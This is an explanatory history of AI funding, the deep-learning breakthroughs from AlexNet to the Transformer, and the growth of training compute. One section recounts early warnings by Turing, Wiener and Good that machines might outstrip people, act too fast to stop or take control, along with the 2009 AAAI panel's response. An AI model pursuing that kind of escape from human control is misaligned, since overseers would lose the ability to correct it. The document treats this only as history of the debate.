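# How machine learning breakthroughs and rising computing power revived AI funding and worry about AI's direction

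## How was AI funded, and who worried about it, before 2012?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as understanding speech, recognising objects or proving theorems. The mathematician John McCarthy coined the name for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. For most of the next half-century, government research money mainly funded the field, which went through at least one long slump, or "AI winter", when funding and interest fell sharply. Since 2012 a method called deep learning, run on fast-growing amounts of computing power, has made AI one of the largest targets of investment in the world. Over the same period, worry about where the technology may lead has spread from a handful of writers to researchers, governments and the heads of the AI companies.

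### Neural networks, in brief

Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a mathematical formula built from many small units, called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the results, and passes on a value that depends on the sum. Training means setting the parameters using examples.

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built an early neural network, the perceptron, in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy. *A brief history of AI* (Toosi, Bottino and colleagues, 2021) describes a demonstration in which a computer learned within 50 attempts to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. A toy version needs one neuron and two parameters, *a* and *b*. The first input is 1 if the card has a mark on the left and 0 if not, and the second input is 1 if it has a mark on the right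 and 0 if not. The neuron multiplies the first input by *a* and the second by *b*, adds the results, and outputs "left" if the total is above zero and "right" if it is below.

Suppose *a* starts at 0.2 and *b* at 0.5. A card marked on the left gives 0.2, so the answer is "left", which is correct. A card marked on the right gives 0.5, so the answer is again "left", which is wrong, and the training rule lowers *b* by a small step, say 0.3, to 0.2. The answer for the next right-marked card is still "left", so the rule lowers *b* again, to −0.1. From then on the network sorts every card correctly, although nobody has written a rule about left and right.

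Each card takes two multiplications and one addition, or three FLOP, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a network. Useful networks need far more FLOP. A network that reads handwritten digits takes in the brightness of every pixel and gives out ten probabilities, one per digit. A document-reading network that Yann LeCun described in 1998 had 60,000 parameters, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Many of the multiplications can run at the same time, which suits a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip designed for video games that has many small processors working at once. An ordinary processor goes through a calculation largely step by step.

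The toy network has a single layer, which limits what it can compute. In 1969 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky pointed out that a one-layer perceptron cannot even compute "one or the other, but not both". Networks with several layers can, but for a long time nobody had an efficient way to train them, because changing a parameter in the middle of a network has complicated effects on the output. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a solution called backpropagation. It starts at the last layer and works backwards, calculating for each parameter whether a small increase would bring the output nearer to the right answer.

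Two kinds of training come up often in the later history. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text across an enormous quantity of writing, and the text itself supplies the right answers. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards instead of supplied answers. It tries something, receives a reward if the result is good, and becomes more likely to repeat what led to the reward. Arthur Samuel's draughts program of 1956 already used a form of reinforcement learning and, as Toosi and colleagues recount, soon played better than Samuel did.

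### Translation, robots and the first cuts

Very little early AI money went to neural networks. Most went to symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts and logical rules for a machine to manipulate, and to practical projects with an obvious military use, such as machine translation. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that turned simple, selected Russian sentences into readable English. Over the next decade the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA funded work on machine translation. The National Academy of Sciences' Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) later put the US government's total spending on it at about $19.8 million.

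ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reported that the funding had produced no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". After eight years, the Georgetown project still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected version took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. In one test, readers of uncorrected machine translations in physics were 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. The committee also found that the government already had more translators than it needed. The committee's chairman asked for $2.5 to $3 million a year for basic research on computers and language, but American funding for machine translation still largely ended. Some of the decline may have preceded the report. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science* soon after it appeared, counted only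 a few US institutions with projects and thought that "the bloom is now off the rose".

The rest of the field depended on the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which set up a computing office in 1962 and became the main American funder of AI for the next three decades. The best history of this funding is the National Academies Press' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999). The agency gave large sums to a few laboratories, chiefly at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and set few specific objectives. One big computing project at MIT spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI. The researchers made large promises in return. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be technically able to take over any human function in an organisation in "much less than 25 years". Minsky declared in 1967 that the problem of artificial intelligence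 would be substantially solved within a generation. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* discusses his prediction alongside the funding cuts that followed.

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no background in AI, to survey the field, and he spent two months on it. The *Lighthill Report* (1973), which the council printed with responses from Stuart Sutherland and others, approved of practical automation and of computer models of the brain. It criticized the work meant to connect the two, above all general-purpose robots. Lighthill's main technical explanation for the field's disappointments was the "combinatorial explosion", in which a program that solves problems by trying combinations soon has too many to try. With ten choices at each step, ten steps give ten billion sequences, and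 a faster computer can handle only another step or two. He also quoted correspondents who, in 1972, still expected machines to exceed human intelligence by 2000.

The Lighthill report made funders lose confidence in British AI for almost a decade. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found in the archives that the research council had steered the report's direction beforehand, so it was less independent than it looked. ALPAC dealt with machine translation, and Lighthill wrote somewhat favourably of neural-network models of the brain, so Toosi and colleagues are mistaken when they write that the two reports mainly attacked neural-network research.

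The evidence for an AI winter in the United States in the 1970s is less clear than most accounts suggest. DARPA did end some projects. It spent $3 million a year for five years on speech understanding, with a target vocabulary of 1,000 words, then dropped a planned second phase after a dispute over whether the best system had passed its tests. Congress, uneasy during the Vietnam War about military influence on universities, also restricted defence research to work with a direct military purpose. The National Academies history dates this law to 1969, but *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), by the historian Thomas Haigh, dates the ban that applied to ARPA to 1973. According to the National Academies history, DARPA's funding for the three main laboratories hardly shrank, while demands for interim reports and tangible results grew.

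Haigh also notes that the AI interest group of the ACM, the main American society for computing, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, supposedly the worst years of the AI winter. Membership does not measure funding, and a field can gain many newcomers while its leading laboratories struggle. Still, "winter" describes machine translation and British AI in those years much better than it describes American AI as a whole.

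### The expert-systems boom and its collapse

The undisputed bust of the 1980s followed a boom in expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as "if this, then that" rules. To build one, engineers interviewed a specialist, wrote rules, ran them on test cases and corrected the ones that failed. MYCIN, a Stanford system of the 1970s, used around 600 rules to diagnose blood infections and did better than medical interns. The commercial showpiece was XCON, which worked out how to assemble customers' computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It began with 480 rules, and DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

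Fear of Japanese competition then prompted governments to invest in AI. Japan's Fifth Generation project was a ten-year plan for intelligent computers, which Toosi and colleagues put at more than $1.3 billion. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor behind many of the early expert systems, campaigned to present it as a threat to American industry. Britain started the Alvey programme and Europe started ESPRIT. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program, with $1 billion planned over ten years and three showcase products: an automated assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving land vehicle for the Army and a battle-management system for the Navy. US federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, according to the National Academies history.

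Some AI researchers were worried by 1984. At the field's main American conference that year, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case in which the vehicles would not drive, the start-ups would fail and everyone would rename their research to avoid the word AI. He said some people were already calling this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists were then debating.

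Most of it happened. Haigh's later column in Communications of the ACM, *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), explains that the market failed because companies that had bought software to replace experts had to hire new experts to maintain it. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules in its software, and few firms could afford that. Cheap general-purpose workstations put the makers of expensive specialised AI computers out of business. DARPA gave up on its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing money towards scientific supercomputing.

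Discussion of AI in English-language books declined as funding fell. By 2010 the term appeared less than a third as often as at its peak, and its use was still falling. That measure probably exaggerates the decline in research, since many researchers carried on under names such as "machine learning", "pattern recognition" or "informatics", as McDermott had predicted.

### Statistics takes over

The work that prospered under those names relied more on data and statistics than on rules. Speech recognition is the clearest case. James and Janet Baker, who came to the DARPA speech programme as graduate students in the 1970s, ignored grammar and meaning and estimated how likely one word was to follow another. Their approach soon outperformed its rivals, and in 1997 their company, Dragon Systems, was selling dictation software with a 23,000-word vocabulary. By the 2000s a favourite general method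 was the support vector machine, which learns to separate two categories by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Its mathematics was clean, and it worked well on modest amounts of data.

These products were useful, but the business was fairly small. A review in the late 1990s put the North American market for expert systems at about $250 million, or about 70 per cent of all commercial AI, which implies a total of roughly $360 million. DARPA's budget for basic research in the information sciences, which included AI, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

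Neural networks had one real commercial success in this period. LeCun's networks, trained with backpropagation at Bell Labs, at one point read more than 10 per cent of the cheques deposited in the United States. But they did badly on larger and more complicated images, and interest faded. One student who took Princeton's AI course in 2008 later wrote in the Understanding AI history that neural networks got one lecture, towards the end of term, and that he came away thinking them a backwater.

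A few groups kept going on public money, though the sums were tiny compared with Strategic Computing's budget. According to the Association of American Universities (AAU), grants from the Defense Department, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation supported the work of Hinton, Rumelhart and the psychologist James McClelland. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) began funding a small programme under Hinton, by then in Toronto, that brought together researchers who still believed in the approach, including LeCun and Yoshua Bengio.

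### Turing, Wiener, Good and the 2009 panel

Worry about AI is as old as the field, and it did not rise and fall with funding. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, said in a 1951 talk that thinking machines, once started, would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised a more specific concern in *Science* in 1960, partly in response to Samuel's draughts program. He warned that a machine may act too fast for people to intervene, so they had better be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. Samuel replied in the same journal that a machine has no will of its own and can only carry out its makers' intentions. This does not fully answer Wiener, who was worried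 about makers who state their intentions badly.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the most influential version in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual task could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The argument holds only if each generation of machines can find the next improvement. If improvements get harder faster than the machines get smarter, the process slows to a halt, and Good had no way to measure which would happen.

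For decades hardly anyone worked on the question full time. In the 2000s a small community formed around it, mostly outside AI departments. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, a research non-profit, in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) popularized a much more optimistic version of the idea.

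The profession responded to this outside attention. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of leading AI researchers on the field's long-term future. It met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. The interim report, Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. One of the panel's groups suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and focusing on nearer-term problems, such as privacy, criminal uses of AI and legal liability for automated decisions.

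The panel's members still agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" to help people study how likely one was. But Horvitz and Selman did not rebut Good's reasoning. They instead contrasted the biologists of 1975, who had faced a sudden new power to alter genes, with AI scientists, who openly called their own field's progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace". That was a fair description in 2009, but it made the panel's calm depend a good deal on progress staying slow. Bart Selman, the panel's co-chair, later recalled in his talk *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the members as too alarmist.

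Little had changed by 2011. That year's ImageNet contest, in which programs compete to name the objects in photographs, drew fewer entries than the first one in 2010. The winner, a support vector machine, was barely more accurate than the previous year's. Fei-Fei Li, who had led the creation of the image collection, began to wonder whether building it had been a mistake. Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, had spent heavily on software that let scientists use its chips for general calculation, but downloads had been falling since 2009. Only a small group of people still took Good's scenario seriously enough to work on it full time, most of them at a few small institutes funded by donations and grants.

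## What did deep learning achieve, and why did it need graphics processors?

The run of disappointing ImageNet contests ended in autumn 2012, when a neural network from the University of Toronto beat its nearest rival by about ten percentage points. The contest's images had to be labelled, so Fei-Fei Li's group used search engines to find candidate photographs and needed people to check them. Li first planned to hire undergraduates, then calculated that they would take more than 18 years. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, cut that to two years, and according to Understanding AI, Li could just about afford to have three people look at each of the 14 million images.

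The contest used part of this collection, about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Each photograph had one correct label, but a program could name five categories for each test photograph because some pictures contained several objects. The program's top-5 error was the share of test photographs whose correct label was not among the five.

The winning error rate was 28.2 per cent in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). In 2012 the Toronto team cut it to 16.4 per cent, or 15.3 per cent with extra training images from the wider collection. The runner-up, using older methods, had an error rate of 26.2 per cent, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. The organisers had changed some categories between years, so the results are not exactly comparable, but the older methods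 had more or less stopped improving.

### How AlexNet worked

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe the winning network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Other researchers soon called it AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky. It is a convolutional network, the kind Yann LeCun had developed to read handwriting. Such a network detects small patterns using filters, which are small grids of parameters that slide across the image. At each position, the network multiplies every pixel under the grid by the parameter over it and adds up the results.

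A filter three pixels wide and three high might have −1 in each cell of the left column, 0 in the middle column and 1 in the right. Over a patch of even brightness, the products sum to 0. Over a patch that is dark (0) in the left column and bright (1) in the right, they sum to 3. The filter can detect this kind of vertical edge anywhere in the picture with only nine parameters. In a real network, training sets the parameters, and nobody decides in advance which patterns the filters should detect.

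Reusing the same few parameters across the whole image greatly reduces the number a layer needs. In *The artificial intelligence renaissance*, Tan and Lim (2018) give the example of a layer that connects each of 1,000 inputs to each of 1,000 outputs, which needs a million parameters. By comparison, a layer of 128 three-by-three filters needs 1,152.

AlexNet takes in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. The first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so applying a filter at one position takes 363 multiplications. Each filter detects one pattern, and the layer produces 96 maps showing where those patterns occur. The next four layers run filters over the maps from the layer before, which lets them respond to combinations of edges and colours, and eventually to parts of objects. After some layers, the network keeps only the largest value in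 each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the maps and makes the exact position of a pattern matter less.

Three fully connected layers follow, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. The last has 1,000 neurons, one per category, and a final formula turns their outputs into probabilities. AlexNet has 60 million parameters, most of them in the first fully connected layer. Each of the five filter layers holds at most 1 per cent of the parameters, yet removing any one of them made the results worse, so the network's depth seems to have mattered as well as its size.

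A network with 60 million parameters and only 1.2 million training images can overfit, which means that it fits peculiarities of the training photographs and then does badly on new ones. The Toronto team had two main defences:

- They trained on random 224-pixel crops of slightly larger images, and on mirror images of those crops. This turned each photograph into 2,048 variants, though very similar ones. Without it, they would have had to use a much smaller network.
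- At each training step they set a random half of the neurons in the first two fully connected layers to zero, a technique called dropout. A neuron then cannot depend on any particular other neuron being there, so it has to learn something useful in many different combinations. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps.

Another change made training faster. Neurons in older networks passed their sums through an S-shaped curve, which is almost flat for large inputs. On the flat part, a small change to a parameter hardly changes the output, so backpropagation makes only tiny adjustments. AlexNet's neurons output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. In a test on a smaller set of images, a network with this type of neuron reached a given accuracy six times faster than one with the older curve.

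The team trained AlexNet on two consumer graphics cards, Nvidia GTX 580s. Each had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so the team put half of the filters on each card, and the cards exchanged results only at certain layers. Training went through the 1.2 million images about 90 times and took five to six days.

The often-quoted comparison of 15.3 per cent with 26.2 per cent slightly overstates AlexNet's lead, because the lower figure came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of them trained on extra data. A single AlexNet had an error of 18.2 per cent, which was still far lower than any other team's. Russakovsky and colleagues record that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks, and that the winning error fell to 11.7 per cent that year and 6.7 per cent in 2014. The 2015 winner had 152 layers. Tan and Lim write that networks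 surpassed human performance at this point, but this is true only of this test, and the human score came mainly from one trained volunteer.

### Why the work suits a GPU

AlexNet's first layer does about 100 million multiplications per image. Over 90 passes through the training set, it does more than ten quadrillion, not counting the other layers or backpropagation. Very few of these multiplications have to be done one after another.

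A fully connected layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons stores its parameters in a table, or matrix, with one row per neuron. Each row gives one weighted sum of the inputs. The layers have to run in order, but no neuron needs the result of another neuron in the same layer, so the computer can work on all 4,096 rows at once. AlexNet trained on batches of 128 images, which makes 524,288 separate sums for this one layer, all calculated in a single matrix multiplication. Backpropagation also consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and programmers can arrange the filter layers in much the same way.

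An ordinary processor has a few powerful cores and uses much of its chip area to store data nearby and manage the order of instructions. A GPU uses more of its area for arithmetic. By the late 2000s, heat and power consumption had mostly stopped single cores from getting faster, so a researcher who wanted a much bigger network could no longer just wait for a better ordinary processor.

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, compared how long a 240-core gaming graphics card and a dual-core processor took to train the same networks on a million examples. The card was 12.9 times faster on the smallest network and 72.6 times faster on the largest, which had 45 million parameters and took 29 minutes to train instead of about 35 hours. The speedup was smaller, about 10 times, on networks whose neurons each received input from only a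 patch of the image, because training them involved many small matrix multiplications instead of a few big ones.

These gains required careful programming. When Raina and colleagues used their card to multiply two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, it took about 20 milliseconds, and the arithmetic took only 0.5 per cent of that time. The rest went on moving data to and from the card. They therefore kept the parameters on the card throughout training and transferred the examples in large batches.

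Raina and colleagues measured networks of a different type from AlexNet, so their speed-up ratios do not carry over exactly. Understanding AI writes that GPUs let the Toronto team train hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor would have. That is well above anything Raina and colleagues measured, and probably too high even for two newer cards. But even if the speed-up was only 30 times, AlexNet's six days of training would have taken six months without GPUs, which is too long to try out many designs.

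### Sixteen thousand cores or twelve GPUs

Google showed in 2012 that ordinary processors could also train a very large network, if a company had enough of them. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion parameters for three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. The network learned from 10 million unlabelled still images taken from YouTube videos. It was trained to reproduce each image from a compressed description, with a penalty that pushed most neurons to stay inactive for any one image.

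Afterwards the researchers searched the network for neurons that responded to particular things. The best face neuron separated faces from other pictures with 81.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 64.8 per cent for answering "not a face" every time. Another neuron responded to cats, and newspapers reported that a computer had taught itself to recognise them. As a check, Le and colleagues removed every training image in which a standard face detector found a face. The best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5 per cent, no better than a simple filter, so the network had learned about faces from seeing them.

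A year later, Coates, Huval and colleagues trained a very similar network, with 1.8 billion parameters, in a couple of days on three machines with four GPUs each (*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, 2013). Their best face neuron reached 88.2 per cent on a comparable test. The hard part was communication between machines. A GPU could work out the parameter changes for one image in milliseconds, but copying them to another machine over an ordinary network cable took at least 8 seconds. The group used the much faster connections found in scientific supercomputers, and gave each GPU its own part of the network to calculate.

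Coates and colleagues then trained a network of 11 billion parameters on 16 machines, but its best neurons were slightly less accurate, falling from 88.2 to 86.5 per cent for faces and from 73.0 to 69.4 per cent for cats. They had made huge networks cheap to train but had not found a good use for the extra size. AlexNet had about a twentieth of the Google network's parameters but much more influence on computer vision. Its developers had labelled images to train it on and a clear contest to win.

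### What had changed since the 1990s

AlexNet's basic design came from LeCun's earlier networks. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes a system that was reading several million cheques a day by the time the paper was published. *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, in Dive into Deep Learning, compares the two networks layer by layer, and nearly all of the difference is in the width of the layers.

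| | LeCun's digit reader (1998) | AlexNet (2012) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layers | 7 | 8 |
| Parameters | 60,000 | 60 million |
| Filters per layer | 6 to 16 | 96 to 384 |
| Neurons in the hidden fully connected layers | 120 and 84 | 4,096 and 4,096 |
| Input | 32 × 32 pixels, grey | 224 × 224 pixels, colour |
| Categories | 10 | 1,000 |
| Training images | 60,000 | 1.2 million |

LeCun could not have trained AlexNet in 1989, when one of his networks took three days on a workstation to learn from 7,291 small images of digits. A laptop from 2020 can repeat that training in about 90 seconds. Even with a supercomputer, he would have lacked the photographs, because collecting and labelling a million of them before search engines and Mechanical Turk would have been very expensive.

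Data and computing power explain most of AlexNet's success, but it also needed dropout to prevent severe overfitting and simpler neurons to train much faster. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

### Speech, Atari and Go

Speech recognition had started to change before AlexNet. Hinton's group trained a speech network on Nvidia GPUs in 2009, and he was surprised by how good it was. He told a conference of about a thousand researchers to buy the cards, then asked Nvidia for a free one, but the company refused.

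Speech recognition systems of the time cut a recording into slices of about a hundredth of a second. One statistical model estimated which speech sound each slice belonged to, and another combined the sounds into likely words. The new method replaced the first model with a deep network, which took in about eleven neighbouring slices at once and gave a probability for each of several thousand possible fragments of sound. In 2012 researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM jointly published their results. On a standard test of recorded telephone conversations, the deep network cut the share of wrong words from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent with the same 309 hours of training speech. The old method needed more than 2,000 hours to do as well. Deep learning had therefore improved speech recognition as well as image recognition, and large companies were already seeing the gains in their own products.

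DeepMind, a London company, then combined deep learning with reinforcement learning. Its deep Q-network, or DQN, learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. The network takes in the last four frames and estimates, for each possible joystick move, the total future reward if the player makes that move and plays well afterwards. The program usually picks the move with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random to explore alternatives.

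The program learns by comparing each estimate with the points it then gains and its estimate for the next move. Suppose the network estimates that moving left is worth 3 points. The program moves left and gains 1 point, and the best move from the new position has an estimated value of 4. Future points count for slightly less, so DQN multiplies the 4 by 0.99 and gets a better estimate of 1 + 3.96 = 4.96. Backpropagation then adjusts the parameters to bring the 3 closer to 4.96. After many such corrections, the estimates for earlier moves also reflect the points those moves lead to later.

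This kind of learning tended to be unstable with neural networks, partly because consecutive frames are nearly identical. DQN stored its most recent million steps and trained on random samples of them. It also calculated its targets with an older copy of the network, so the targets did not shift with every correction.

DeepMind tested DQN on seven games in 2013 and 49 in 2015, using the same design and settings for every game and without telling it the rules. In the 2015 test, DQN beat earlier reinforcement-learning methods on 43 games and reached more than three-quarters of a professional tester's score on 29. It needed about 38 days of play for each game, far more than a person does, and it scored nothing at *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must do many things right before earning any points.

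Go was a harder test, and a clear example of the combinatorial explosion that James Lighthill had blamed in 1973 for AI's failures. A player typically has around 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can search every possible game. DeepMind, by then part of Google, used convolutional networks to choose which small part of the possibilities to search.

AlphaGo's "policy network" learned from 30 million positions in games between strong human players, and it predicted the human's next move 57 per cent of the time. A copy then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. Those games supplied the training data for a "value network", which estimated who would win from a given position. During a match, the policy network limited the search to a few promising moves at each step, and the value network evaluated positions without playing them out. AlphaGo also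 played quick games to the end from each position and averaged their results with the value network's estimate.

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. Many experts had thought such a win was about a decade away. Training the networks took roughly a month on 50 GPUs, and the main multi-machine version in DeepMind's paper used 176 GPUs to play. By then Google was also making its own chips for matrix arithmetic. Tan and Lim trace these chips to a calculation that Google would have to double its data centres if all its users spoke to its voice service for three minutes a day.

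### The Transformer

Language was harder to process efficiently on GPUs. The leading translation systems of the mid-2010s used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a running summary after each word. Each summary depends on the previous one, so the computer cannot work on them all at once. Training passes corrections back through the same chain, and over a long text these tend to shrink to nothing or grow uncontrollably. Researchers had designs that eased this second problem, but the dependence of each step on the last is inherent to recurrent networks.

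In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the Transformer, a design that does without recurrence. It relies on attention, a mechanism that earlier translation systems had used alongside recurrence. The network turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query represents the information to look for, the key represents what the token contains, and the value is the information it passes on. To update a token, the network multiplies its query with the key of every token, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for each key. It then converts the scores into weights that sum to one and uses them to take a weighted average of the values.

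In "the dog dropped the stick because it was tired", suppose the query for "it" scores 2 with the key for "dog" and 0 with the key for "stick". Ignoring the other words, the standard formula gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the updated version of "it" contains mostly information about the dog. In matrix form, with all the queries in *Q*, the keys in *K* and the values in *V*, the whole operation is

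softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

where *d* is the length of a key, dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large, and softmax is the formula that turns scores into weights. (The scores in the example are the ones after this division.)

This is two matrix multiplications with a simple step in between, which GPUs handle well. For a text of 1,000 tokens, a recurrent layer needs 1,000 steps one after another, while a Transformer layer processes every token at once. The Transformer layer has to make a million comparisons between tokens, and doubling the length of the text quadruples that number, but on GPUs the benefit of working in parallel far outweighed the extra work. The largest version trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs and scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German test, which measures overlap with human translations. That was more than 2 points above the best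 earlier system, with a fraction of the training computation.

The same property made the Transformer well suited to pretraining. If later tokens are hidden from each position, developers can train the network to predict the next token at all 1,000 positions of a text at once, although it must still generate text one token at a time. Developers could now usefully apply far more computing power to a single language model than before, and they did so.

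Language models now do work that very few researchers in 2017 would have predicted for 2026. They act as agents, using software tools on their own for long stretches, and often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, on 20 November 2026. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

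## How fast has AI's computing power grown, and can the growth last?

Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP (a 5 followed by 17 zeros). The largest known training run took about 5 × 10²⁶, a billion times as much, according to an estimate by Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models. That run produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. A billionfold rise in just under thirteen years averages about fivefold a year. Growth was uneven, though, and researchers who measured it at different points in that period got rates ranging from tenfold a year to almost nothing.

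### Two ways to estimate training compute

Companies rarely publish how much computing power they use to train their models, so most figures are estimates. In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI explained how to make these estimates.

One way is to count the operations. A language model uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. Backpropagation then takes about twice as much work again, because at every layer it has to calculate how the error depends on the layer's parameters and also how it depends on the layer's inputs. That adds 4 FLOP, so

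training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. It leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which add little unless the texts are very long. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a Georgetown University report that borrowed OpenAI's title, gives 3,640 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a whole day, so this figure also equals about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

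The other way to estimate training computation is to multiply the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the training time and the utilisation, which is the share of the top speed that the chips reach. For AlexNet, OpenAI multiplied two graphics cards by 1.58 trillion FLOP a second, 5.5 days and an assumed utilisation of 33 per cent, and got 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Counting operations gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷. An Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, has reached 163 trillion FLOP a second in real training. At that speed, one A100 would need about 61 years to do GPT-3's training computation, and a thousand would need about 22 days.

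Utilisation is the weak point of the hardware method, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Meta disclosed the details needed to check it for Llama 3.1 405B. According to Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Meta used 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days. At a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second each, they would have done 10²⁶ FLOP. The actual total was 4 × 10²⁵, so utilisation was about 40 per cent.

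OpenAI aimed for estimates that were right within a factor of two or three. An error of that size hardly matters in a billionfold rise. But when compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of three equals about eight months of growth, so claims about the last year or two are much less certain than claims about the last ten. They have also become harder to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models. When Epoch AI has no information about the operations or hardware used to train a model, it can only infer the compute from the model's test scores.

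### Why the measurements disagree

Amodei and Hernandez looked at 15 well-known systems that used a lot of computing power for their time. Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned Go only by playing against itself, training compute rose 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. At the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, compute would have risen roughly sixfold over the same period.

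In a 2019 addendum, OpenAI extended the data back to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron and found that training compute had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, close to the pace of Moore's law. The AI winters and booms barely show in those figures. Computers kept getting cheaper whether or not AI was in favour, and until 2012 their falling price seems to have affected training compute more than enthusiasm for AI did.

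After 2012, researchers learned to use more chips at once. Most large experiments ran on one to eight GPUs until 2014, and on 10 to 100 from 2014 to 2016. Then techniques such as much larger batches of training examples let still more chips work in parallel. This was a trend in the biggest experiments, not in AI research generally. The original Transformer, probably the most influential design of the period, took only about 15 times as much compute as AlexNet, while AlphaGo Zero took about 20,000 times as much as the Transformer.

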